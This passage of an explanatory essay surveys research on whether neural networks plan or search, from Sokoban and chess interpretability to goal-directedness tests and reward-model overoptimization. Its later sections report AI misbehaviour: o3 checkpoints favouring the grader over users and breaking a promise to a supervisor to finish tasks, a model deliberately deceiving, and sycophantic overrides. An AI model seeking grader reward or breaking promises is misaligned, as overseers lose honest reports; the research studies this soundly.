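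The researchers checked this division by *ablation*, disabling part of a network to see what gets worse. At each step they erased what the chosen channels had stored and let the network recompute them from the current board. The channels still worked but could no longer carry a plan from one step to the next. Ablating all 59 path channels this way cut the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while ablating the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Because the two groups differ in size, the researchers also ablated a random 37 of the path channels, which still cut the share by 41.3 per cent.

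The network builds its plan from both ends. As a simplified example, suppose a box is on the first square of a corridor and its target is on the ninth, so the player must push the box right from each of squares 1 to 8. The network first marks "push right" on squares 1 and 8. At each update, its weights copy the marks to the neighbouring squares, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Three updates complete the route, whereas extending it from the box alone would take seven.

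The paper calls the weights that do this *plan extension kernels*. They encode that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, which is part of a transition model. The weights that continue a route in a straight line are larger than those that turn it, so routes tend to turn only when something blocks them.

The path channels receive negative numbers at walls and other obstacles. The same weights that extend a route also spread these negative numbers back along it, which erases its last few squares and lets another route take over. In one large level, the route growing back from the target went up, turned at a wall and ran into a second wall. It then shrank back to an earlier junction and continued in the other direction. When the researchers changed the negative numbers at the second wall to positive ones, the network kept a route that went straight through the wall.

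Routes also compete, because the channels for different directions have negative weights between them. On each square, the strongest direction suppresses the others. In a level built for the experiment, a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared at first, but the slightly stronger one eliminated the other within two steps. When the weights between the two channels were set to zero, both routes stayed active.

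### Whether the Sokoban network searches

The network clearly meets three of the criteria. Researchers can read its plan and change its behaviour by editing the plan, and extra computation improves the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the network solves 4.7 per cent more levels with extra thinking time. The 2024 study attributes this figure to six extra steps, and the later study attributes it to showing the network the first position ten times. The network also has at least part of a transition model.

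It is less clear whether the network compares alternatives. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search. They had tried to train a probe to find a predicted value for each plan, but failed. They also found that the thinking time a level required did not depend on how many positions the route-finding algorithm A* would have to examine. But they later described the competition between routes, which is a kind of comparison that a probe for the value of whole plans could easily miss.

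The network seems to keep whichever route connects first, which in ordinary play is usually the shortest because routes grow at a steady rate. In another experiment, the researchers gave the network two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each needing two more squares to reach the target. The network completed both and kept the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the network kept the shorter one.

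This is a local form of search by the definition used here. The network generates partial routes, and their strengths, which depend on targets and obstacles, determine which ones survive. But it doesn't appear to add up the expected reward of each complete plan and pick the plan with the highest total.

The researchers' descriptions of the network vary. The 2025 paper says that they "partially reverse-engineer" it and calls its algorithm "planning-like". The paper also says that the network settles whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, likewise calls the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, but says it has only "sort of a value function". Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires an explicitly represented objective, and it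 is debatable whether the strengths of competing routes are explicit enough.

Much of the network remains unexplained. The researchers don't know what makes it sometimes switch from one box to another and then return to the first. Moving the player by one square can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. Taufeeque and colleagues found the main mechanisms in four other networks of the same design, so these mechanisms don't seem to be an accident of one training run, though a different design might learn a different algorithm.

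### Look-ahead in a chess network

The policy network of Leela Chess Zero is a harder case. It has 109 million parameters, compared with about 1.3 million for the Sokoban network, and its developers built it to win games, not to be easy to study. It is a 15-layer transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without its usual tree search, using about 22,500 puzzles that it solves but a weaker version does not.

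In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because it looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect that choice before White has made any move.

*Activation patching* tests this. The researchers run the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position, such as one with a piece missing. They repeat the first run, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the probability of the correct move falls, the original activations carried information the network needed. Jenner and colleagues chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, so that the test would pick out more than simple pattern recognition.

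The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations in a middle layer reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Doing the same to the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, would on average lower 50 per cent only to 37 per cent.

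The researchers also found that some of this information travels through the transformer's *attention heads*, which copy information from one square to another. One head often carries it from the second move's destination to the first move's destination, where the network uses it to choose the first move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting that single link, out of about 1.5 million in the network, would lower a 50 per cent probability for the correct move to 18 per cent or less.

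Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces, such as the squares a knight could reach. In puzzles with a longer solution, Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece that would land on the second move's destination square and blocked them from carrying information out of that square. In 60 per cent of cases, the effect was large enough to cut a 50 per cent probability of the correct move to 18 per cent or less. The network therefore seems to use these heads to work out what the piece could do from its new square, which is one part of a transition model.

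Finally, a probe predicted the landing square of the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The 92 per cent applies to difficult puzzles that have one clear solution and that Leela solves, so it doesn't describe ordinary positions, where the network may rely on heuristics.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

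Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended their methods to longer lines and to alternative lines. Counting each player's moves separately, Cruz found traces of the fifth and seventh moves as well as the third. The signal for the seventh was weak, though stronger than in a random network. The information's route through the network varies with the position. One head matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and another when it does not.

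To study alternative moves, Cruz used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where the network gave each move a probability of about half. Replacing the activations for the first move of one line made the other line more likely. Replacing the activations for a later move in the same line often had the same effect.

A network that compared the two lines would behave this way, but so would one that assessed each line separately, because the probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so making one move less likely makes the other more likely. Cruz says he can't tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

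A chess program that searches has to consider the opponent's replies, but neither study found that the squares of the opponent's moves had much effect of their own. Cruz could nevertheless decode those moves from the activations using probes. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of their puzzles, where the opponent usually captures the piece that has just moved.

Leela's policy network thus meets the first two criteria in these puzzles, and partly meets the third. Some evidence suggests that it compares alternatives, but that evidence is weak. Researchers can't test the effect of giving it extra thinking time, as they did with the Sokoban network, because it chooses each move in a single pass through a fixed number of layers.

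### Correct solutions that later layers override

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked whether the look-ahead in the same network determines its moves. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to show which move the network would make if it stopped there. Play generally became stronger from layer to layer, and more than half of the gain came in the last three layers.

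In 8,648 puzzles, however, a middle layer preferred the correct move but the final output did not. The same selection rules gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved, so these failures are not rare. Nearly half of the 8,648 solutions end in checkmate.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' three tests on these positions to check whether the look-ahead had failed and the middle layers had found the right move by luck. The destinations of future moves still mattered, the same attention head still carried information back to the first move, and probes could predict the later move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. In 97 per cent of the failures, the network's second output, which estimates the chance of winning, rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose.

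A preference for safe play appears to have overridden the solution. About 87 per cent of the correct lines involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of the puzzles the network chose a quiet move instead. The researchers used the evaluation rules of an old version of Stockfish to measure how much each layer's preferred moves improved the player's safety. The late layers gave safety more weight than the earlier ones.

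They then tried to reverse this by *steering*, or adding a fixed set of numbers to a layer's activations. They calculated which change would reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network, and applied it near the end of the network. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Caution is evidently right in some positions, and the late layers that cause these failures also account for much of the network's strength.

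The training objective doesn't seem to be at fault. Leela's policy learns to imitate the results of a tree search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the 8,648 positions. On average, it gave 93.1 per cent of its visits to the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have been trained to play the right move. The researchers think the network learned a habit that suits ordinary games and carried it over to positions where it is wrong.

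Finding an algorithm inside a network therefore doesn't show what controls its output. In thousands of positions, Leela's look-ahead finds a checkmate that the network doesn't play, so Jenner and colleagues' results alone aren't enough to predict its moves reliably. Missing a mate in two also doesn't show that the network can't look ahead, because its middle layers may already have found the answer. To predict behaviour from an internal algorithm, researchers also have to measure how often the algorithm's answer reaches the output, and in which situations it doesn't.

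### Planning in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, but a good choice of token can depend on what comes later. For example, a model that is going to write "owl" has to write "an", not "a", before it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in a similar way.

The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". They had trained a simpler network to stand in for parts of the model, using features that people can interpret more easily. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added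 a feature for "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

This result meets the first two criteria, because the researchers could read the planned word in advance, and changing it changed the whole line. It doesn't establish the others. Two candidate words were active together, but that alone doesn't show the model scored them against each other. Once the last word is fixed, the model may write towards it without comparing complete lines, much as the pursuer flies towards its meeting point.

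The result is also narrower than the Sokoban findings. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that Anthropic's explanations are valid only for the prompts its researchers examined. The plan extension kernels are part of the Sokoban network's weights, so they operate on every level.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem. It describes the evidence on Claude's rhymes as qualitative and proposes much simpler measures of implicit planning, which it applies to rhyming and question answering. These measures make it easier to test many prompts and models, but they show whether a later word influences earlier ones, which is a weaker property than search.

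Other work on language models supports both sides. Pal and colleagues showed in 2023 that later tokens can to some extent be predicted from a model's activations at earlier ones. As Jenner and colleagues note, that study didn't focus on whether the model uses this information to choose the next token. On the other side, Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues, which found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general algorithm. The questions that recent models can answer without written reasoning suggest that their layers do a great deal of computation for each token, but they don't show whether any of that computation compares plans.

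Language models can also override correct answers, as Leela does. Sandmann and colleagues mention two cases. In a 2024 study by Halawi and colleagues, a prompt contained examples with wrong answers. The correct answer was readable in the model's middle layers, but the late layers replaced it with one that followed the examples. In 2026, another group found a similar override when a model's tendency to agree with the user conflicted with the correct answer.

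## Testing for goal-directedness from behaviour

People outside a company often can't examine a system's activations, but they can change the system's situation and watch what it does. Psychologists use such experiments to find out whether an animal acts to get a particular result. The same method works on machines, and it helps settle whether search is what distinguishes goal-directed behaviour.

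### Making the reward undesirable

In the standard experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Later, away from the lever, researchers give it pellets followed by an injection that makes it sick, until it dislikes the pellets. They then return the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers food. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) calls the pressing a *goal-directed action* if the rat now presses less than rats that had the pellets and the injections on separate days. If it presses just as much, although it would refuse a pellet, the pressing is a *habit*, which the surroundings trigger automatically.

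The food supply has to be off during the test. Otherwise the rat could learn from the new pellets that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and press less even if it had never connected the lever with a particular food.

The same action can be goal-directed at one time and a habit at another. In one of Bouton's experiments, rats could earn food by pressing a lever only while a tone was on, and they earned some during about half of the tones. Their pressing was still goal-directed after about 1,054 rewards, although other training methods can produce a habit after about 360. When the rats earned food during every tone, their pressing became a habit. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to an action once its result is predictable. A change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can make a habit goal-directed again.

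*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) gives two criteria for goal-directed action: the animal must know what the action leads to, and must want that result at the time. The paper links goal-directed action to planning, in which the animal uses an internal model to search a tree of possible futures. It links habit to *cached values*, which are stored estimates of how well each action has turned out in the past. A cached value doesn't record what the results were, so it stays the same when a food reward becomes nauseating.

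Evidence that rats search comes from maze studies, not from the lever experiment, which doesn't test for it. Rats learning a maze often pause at junctions and look back and forth, and they do this less as they gain experience. Dolan and Dayan also describe recordings of brain cells that normally signal where a rat is. When a rat is at a junction, the cells for locations along the paths ahead can fire in sequence, as if the rat were trying out those paths.

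Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that a goal-directed action can look like a habit if the experimenters haven't made its result undesirable enough. Someone testing a machine likewise has to check that it has received the information about the new goal before concluding that it isn't goal-directed.

### A maze in which the food moves

Imagine a junction between two corridors. The left one runs through rooms A1, A2 and A3, and the right one through B1, B2 and B3. The doors open only forwards. An animal has learned that A3 contains food worth 10 and B3 contains nothing. If each step of delay multiplies the value of food by 0.9, room A1 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, and B1 is worth nothing.

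The experimenters now move the food to B3. They carry the animal to both end rooms, so it learns of the change without walking either route, and then put it back at the junction. An animal with cached values still values A1 at 8.1 and B1 at 0, so it goes left. A planner uses its forward model to simulate both corridors, predicts food at the end of the right one, and goes right.

A third method also gets this right. The *successor representation* stores how much time the animal can expect to spend in each later room, with later visits counting for less. If M(s, s′) is that figure for room s′ starting from room s, and r(s′) is the reward there, the value of s is

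V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) r(s′)

Here M(B1, B3) is 0.81. When the reward in B3 changes to 10, the formula gives 8.1 for B1 and 0 for A1, so the animal goes right. It has to compare the two neighbouring rooms, but it doesn't have to trace the corridors, because it made the predictions in M in advance. The method is a form of amortization that lets the reward be specified later. It needs a lot of storage, since M has a million entries for a maze with 1,000 rooms.

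An animal that relies on M can choose the wrong path after a door is locked. Suppose it has learned that B3 has food worth 10 and A3 has food worth 5. The experimenters lock the door between B2 and B3 and put the animal in B2, where it finds the door shut. It corrects the entries for B2, but M(B1, B3) is still 0.81. Back at the junction, it compares 8.1 on the right with 4.05 on the left, so it walks to the locked door. An animal using cached values makes the same mistake. A planner that has added the locked door to its model goes left.

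Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, obtained these results in simulations of larger mazes, based on the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments with rats. No choice of learning rate or other setting made a failing method succeed. There is some evidence that real animals can find a detour immediately, so Russek and colleagues doubt that this version of the successor representation accounts for all animal planning.

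These experiments therefore distinguish systems by what they store in fixed form. A system that passes the test when the food is moved may still have fixed predictions about where each route leads.

### Moving the cart's marker

A similar experiment works on the cart. Suppose the cart is at 10 and someone moves its marker from 0 to 4, without retraining or reprogramming the controller.

| Controller | First move | Heads for the new marker? | Compares moves at run time? |
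|---|---|---|---|
| The formula −0.618(x − g), where g is the marker's position | −3.7 | Yes | No |
| A planner that scores every move in steps of 0.1 | −3.7 | Yes | Yes |
| A policy network trained only with the marker at 0 | −6.2 | No | No |
| A network that takes the marker's position as an input | About −3.7 | Yes, if its training covered such positions | No |

The formula from linear-quadratic control and the network with a goal input both pass the test without searching, as would a guided missile given a new target. One reader of *On Goal-Models* gave a more general example, the *decision transformer*. It trains on recordings of behaviour, such as games, and learns to predict the next action given how things turned out. A user then specifies the outcome they want, such as a win, and the network predicts the action that would have come before it. This takes little computation and works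 fairly well, although the network doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to bring about the outcome.

Failing the test doesn't show that a system has no search either. If the programmer had hard-coded the marker's position as 0, the planner would still search for the best way to get there, even though it was the wrong place. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah compares two tic-tac-toe players. One looks up its move in a table, and the other works out the best move from the rules by *minimax*, a search that assumes the opponent will also play its best moves. They play identically until the rules change so that three in a row loses. Then the minimax player adapts and the table fails. But only the minimax player takes the rules as an input. Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 positions, so a table with an entry for each position under each version of the rules would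 adapt just as well.

Shah concludes that choosing actions by search is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for goal-directedness. His example of search without a real goal is an agent that looks for actions whose names begin with A. A more practical example is a *SAT solver*, a program for problems like 3-SAT. Suppose a hospital's rules for Monday are "Ann or Bob works", "Bob works or Ann doesn't" and "Carol works if Bob does". The solver first tries leaving Bob out, finds that Ann would have to be both present and absent, and backtracks. It then puts Bob and Carol on the rota and stops.

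If Bob falls ill on Monday morning, the solver does nothing about it. A manager who wants the ward staffed will add a clause and run the solver again, so the manager and the solver together pursue a result in the world. One could say the solver's own goal is to satisfy the clauses, and it would pass a test that changed them. That goal concerns only a list of clauses, so it gives the solver no reason to interfere with anything in the hospital.

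### The same behaviour from different machines

Two systems can respond identically to every input and still work differently. The alignment researcher Mark Xu illustrates this in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021) with *finite automata*, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and accept or reject it. A *deterministic* automaton has exactly one next state for each symbol, while a *nondeterministic* one may have several and accepts the string if any resulting path ends in an accepting state.

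Suppose the task is to accept strings of 0s and 1s whose tenth symbol from the end is a 1. The nondeterministic machine starts a new path at every 1, treating it as the tenth symbol from the end, and counts nine more symbols. If one of these paths reaches nine just as the string ends, the machine accepts. This takes 11 states. A deterministic machine has only one path, so it has to keep track of the last ten symbols, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. For the thirtieth symbol from the end, the nondeterministic machine needs 31 states and the deterministic one about a billion. In general, the deterministic equivalent of a nondeterministic machine with n states can need up to 2ⁿ states, one for every set of states that the paths could be in.

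Xu calls a machine behaviourally nondeterministic if its behaviour is simpler to describe as nondeterministic, even if its mechanism is deterministic. By analogy, treating a system as pursuing a goal may be the best way to predict it, even if it has no separate goal and optimization process inside. Xu conjectures that goal-directed behaviour and this internal structure will usually occur together if the goals are complicated enough and the environments diverse enough, but lists this as an open question.

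The philosopher Ned Block made the extreme version of this point in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible stretch of conversation up to a fixed length. It would pass any conversational test of intelligence within that limit just by looking up replies. The same objection applies to every behavioural test for goals, because a large enough lookup table could contain the right response to every change the tester might make.

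Such a table is usually impossible to build. A robot that receives ten yes-or-no readings at each of 30 steps can have 2³⁰⁰ different histories, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A smaller table would be easy to expose. If it covers 1 per cent of the situations and gives wrong answers in the rest, it has a one in a million chance of passing three tests chosen at random.

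We can therefore learn about a system's mechanism from its behaviour when the system has far too little storage for a table of answers and the tester chooses situations unpredictably from the whole range. Success then shows that the system computes its answers from something the situations have in common. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network is an example, since its parameters hold about 8.6 billion bits and chess has roughly 10⁴⁴ positions.

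This still doesn't show that it searches. The task with the tenth symbol has a third solution, a ten-bit memory that drops the oldest symbol whenever a new one arrives. This memory needs neither branching paths nor a written-out table of 1,024 states. To infer search from behaviour, the tester also needs a reason to think that no compact rule gives the right answers. Nobody knows such a rule for chess, but the earlier theorems showed that proving none exists is very hard.

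### Recovering a world model from a policy

Behaviour can reveal more about what a system has learned than about how it chooses actions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of how its environment works. Their *world model* is a transition model that estimates the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

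They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see the current state and reach any state from any other, and the transition probabilities don't change over time. The agent's policy takes a goal as input, which can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

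The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose that pushing a certain door opens it with an unknown probability P. The tester asks the agent to push the door ten times and make it open either at most r times or more than r times. Richens and colleagues show how to tell from the agent's actions which alternative it is pursuing. If P is 0.7, the door has a 35 per cent chance of opening at most six times and a 62 per cent chance of opening at most seven times. An agent that always picks the likelier alternative will switch from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches seven. From a switch at seven, the tester can infer that P is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes and a switch at 70, the range narrows to between 0.694 and 0.704.

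For an imperfect agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this is about 0.07. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.9) gives the same accuracy if the guarantee extends to 901 subgoals. The theorem is uninformative about agents that pursue only immediate results because, as a second theorem shows, such an agent can behave perfectly even though none of the probabilities can be recovered from its policy.

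Few real agents can meet a guarantee that covers every goal. Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state.

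Richens and colleagues caution that the theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. In the cart example, an engineer who knows that the controller minimizes the total of x² + u² can work out the motor's strength from the 0.618 in the formula, because a motor half as strong would give 0.78. The formula therefore contains information about how the cart responds, but the controller only multiplies x by a fixed number and never uses that information to predict anything.

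### Goals that depend on the observer

All these tests assume that the tester knows which goal to test for. Rajcic and Søgaard's doubts apply to this assumption. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes only how well the observer's formal model fits the system.

If the mouse in their maze runs to the cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its behaviour in one maze fits all three. If a second mouse wants the same piece, the first might move away from the cheese because it has no interest in it or because it is trying to mislead its rival. An observer whose model leaves out the rival will count the move as evidence that the first mouse doesn't want the cheese.

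Lack of ability causes a similar problem. A stone in the maze does as well as a stone can, so a careless definition could count it as perfectly directed at reaching the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard describe one remedy, which is to measure a system's abilities first and then ask how fully it uses them to pursue the goal.

Their objection is strong against giving a system a single score for goal-directedness. It is weaker against the lever experiment, which tests only whether pressing depends on the value of one food. Two observers can agree on the result even if they disagree about what else the rat wants. But the experiment supports a narrower conclusion, since a rat that keeps pressing for food it dislikes may have a habit, or it may enjoy the click of the lever.

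### Changing what a model believes about its grader

At least two goals fit a language model's reinforcement learning equally well. The model may try to do what its users or developers want, or it may try to satisfy the *grader*, the program that scores its answers. Both goals produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what people want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two goals by changing what models believed.

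In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model, each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't simply imitate a described behaviour. If both copies wrote code in the style they believed the grader preferred, the grader's wishes had more influence than the users'.

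The two preferences had to conflict. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models tended to assume that everyone else shared it. Højmark and colleagues also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a model might disbelieve them or recognize that it was being tested.

The method was tested on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, possibly because the original model already did.

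They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. Behaviour changed much less across versions in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to do its work.

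| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty | Broke its promise when it believed the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any of the documents. The documents' main effect was therefore to make it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A tester who saw only the 9 per cent figure might have concluded that the model valued keeping its word.

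The trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Højmark and colleagues also found that models sometimes failed to recall the new beliefs during a task. If a model showed no preference for the grader, it might not have had one, or the documents might have failed to instil the new beliefs. Weak devaluation causes the same ambiguity in animal experiments.

The experiment shows whose wishes the model's behaviour depends on, but not how the model gets from those wishes to an action. A model that compared the likely scores for honesty and deception would produce these results, but so would one that had learned to do whatever the grader rewards, without comparing anything. In one transcript, the late version reasoned through the choice in writing. It recalled that the leadership wanted honesty, noted that an honest answer would fail the grader's tests, and decided to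 make the promise and break it. Højmark and colleagues selected that transcript by hand, so it doesn't show how often the model reasons this way.

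## Checking which risks go away when run-time search is removed

A model that has learned to get high scores from its grader may do so with or without comparing plans, so removing run-time search may leave some of the danger in place. Beren Millidge, who wrote Conjecture's 2022 post on direct and amortized optimization, made the best-known argument that removing search makes systems much safer.

### Millidge's argument

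The argument has four steps:

1. A direct optimizer works out each answer afresh, so more run-time compute lets it consider more plans and look further ahead. With enough compute, its behaviour can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before.
2. An amortized system has only learned to predict solutions like those in its training data. In unfamiliar situations, everything depends on how well the network generalizes, and networks don't generalize arbitrarily far.
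3. Extra data and compute make the network match the solutions in its training data more closely, with diminishing returns. Its abilities should therefore grow gradually, in a way that developers can forecast.
4. If dangerous behaviour is very unlikely under the distribution that the data come from, a closer match makes the system safer. The main danger left is that the network generalizes wrongly.

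Millidge concluded that amortized systems are probably much safer than planners, and that developers could in theory work out before release how an amortized system would behave in unfamiliar situations. He expected advanced AI to combine both kinds of optimization and rely mostly on amortization, but said he was highly uncertain.

The first two steps do differ. Suppose a delivery robot has three options at each move and enough computing power to compare all 243 routes of five moves. It has always kept to the pavement. Its owner triples its computing power, so it can compare all 729 routes of six moves, and it finds that cutting through a garden is quicker. Nothing in its past behaviour indicated this. A policy network trained on recordings of the robot keeping to the pavement does the same calculation on any processor, so a faster one only produces the same answer sooner.

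Real planners depart from past behaviour more slowly than the phrase "arbitrarily far" suggests. With ten options at each move, looking one move further ahead takes ten times as much computation. Millidge himself noted that planners do much worse outside board games, in settings with many possible actions, a lot of chance or hidden information.

The second step also has some support, because networks usually become less competent outside their training data. Ruoss and colleagues' smallest chess network lost about 500 rating points when the back-row pieces were shuffled, and the arm's network gives useless angles for a target out of reach. A useless answer can still do harm, but not by carrying out an ingenious plan.

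The forecast in the third step is weaker. Developers can measure how a network's error falls as the network grows, but they measure this on data similar to the training data. One of Millidge's readers asked why the same trend should hold elsewhere, since nobody can list all the unfamiliar situations a system might meet. Another reader objected to reassuring people by describing a network as a model of a distribution, because any behaviour fits that description, including a dangerous optimizer's.

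### Plans that nobody foresaw

The fourth step depends on where the training data come from. A third reader pointed out that developers can also use compute to generate data. In reinforcement learning, extra compute mostly goes toward more attempts at the task. With more attempts, a system tries more of the possible solutions, including those that people feared a planner would find.

Suppose the robot's developers train a policy network in a simulator, and the untrained robot wanders through the garden once in 10,000 runs. A million runs at that rate would include about 100 of these unusually fast deliveries. Training makes highly rewarded behavior more likely, so the finished network may head straight for the garden even though it does no planning at run time. An owner who chose this network to avoid surprises could therefore still find the robot going through the garden.

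AlphaZero is a real example of this. Its policy network was trained on 44 million chess games in which a tree search chose the moves, so it learned solutions that the search had discovered. Removing the search afterwards makes the program weaker but doesn't remove those solutions from the network.

Millidge's side can reasonably reply that developers can examine training data before anyone uses the system and exclude some kinds of situation from training, whereas a planner makes its plans during use, when there may be no time to check them.

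This is an advantage, but checking is still hard. At one game a minute, a person would need about 84 years without a break to read AlphaZero's chess games. A program could filter the games, but it would have to recognize dangerous solutions. A program that can do that could also screen a planner's candidates as they come up. The reader who raised the objection suspected that pruning the data would be as hard as pruning the search.

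How much the risk falls therefore depends on the training method. It falls most for networks that copy people's recorded behaviour, because the recordings contain few plans that nobody has thought of. It falls much less for networks trained by reinforcement learning or on the results of a search, a group that includes today's reasoning models.

### Errors in the score

A planner picks the plan with the highest score, so it tends to pick plans whose scores are too high. Training can also favor such plans, before the system is ever run. Language models allow a direct comparison of search and training, because a developer can use the same reward model either for best-of-n sampling at run time or for reinforcement learning, after which the model writes a single answer.

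Researchers often measure the strength of the optimization by the KL divergence of the new behaviour from the original. For best-of-n, there is a formula. Let u be the share of the model's possible answers, weighted by probability, that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has density n uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 answers must all score lower. This density is also the factor by which selection makes such an answer more likely, so the divergence is the average of its logarithm:

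KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n for the best of n answers. For n = 16, the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. The formula is exact if the model's answers practically never repeat or tie in score, and is otherwise an upper bound. For example, if the model always gives the same answer, the divergence is zero for every n.

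Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the quality of the answers changes as this divergence grows. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and used the large one to measure the true score.

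The true score rose at first and then fell, although the small model's score kept going up. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that these curves fitted well:

Best-of-n: true score = d(α − βd)
Reinforcement learning: true score = d(α − β log d)

The numbers α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. To see the shape of the first curve, let α = 1 and β = 0.2, which are invented values:

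| Answers sampled (n) | Divergence (nats) | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1.16 |

Most of the benefit of best-of-n sampling comes from the first few samples. Beyond about 1,400 samples, drawing more mostly yields answers that the reward model overrates. Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-n after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

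With reinforcement learning, the true score also rose and then fell. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n to reach a given true score, and much more before that score declined. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using divergence to compare the two methods. The methods looked more alike when their true scores were compared at equal scores from the small reward model. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores but reached a higher peak true score.

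Moving the optimization into training therefore doesn't prevent over-optimization, and in one respect makes it easier. Best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before. If the model gives a certain bad answer once in a million times, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million, however highly the reward model scores it. Reinforcement learning has no such cap and could make that answer the usual one. Few developers would generate 60,000 answers to every question, but a trained model can be as heavily optimized as if they did, while generating only one.

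Random noise in the reward model explains part of the loss. If noise accounts for half of the variation in the model's scores, only half of each apparent gain is real. But normally distributed noise would only slow the improvement, not reverse it. The decline therefore means either that the noise has a different distribution or that optimization reaches kinds of answers the reward model misjudges.

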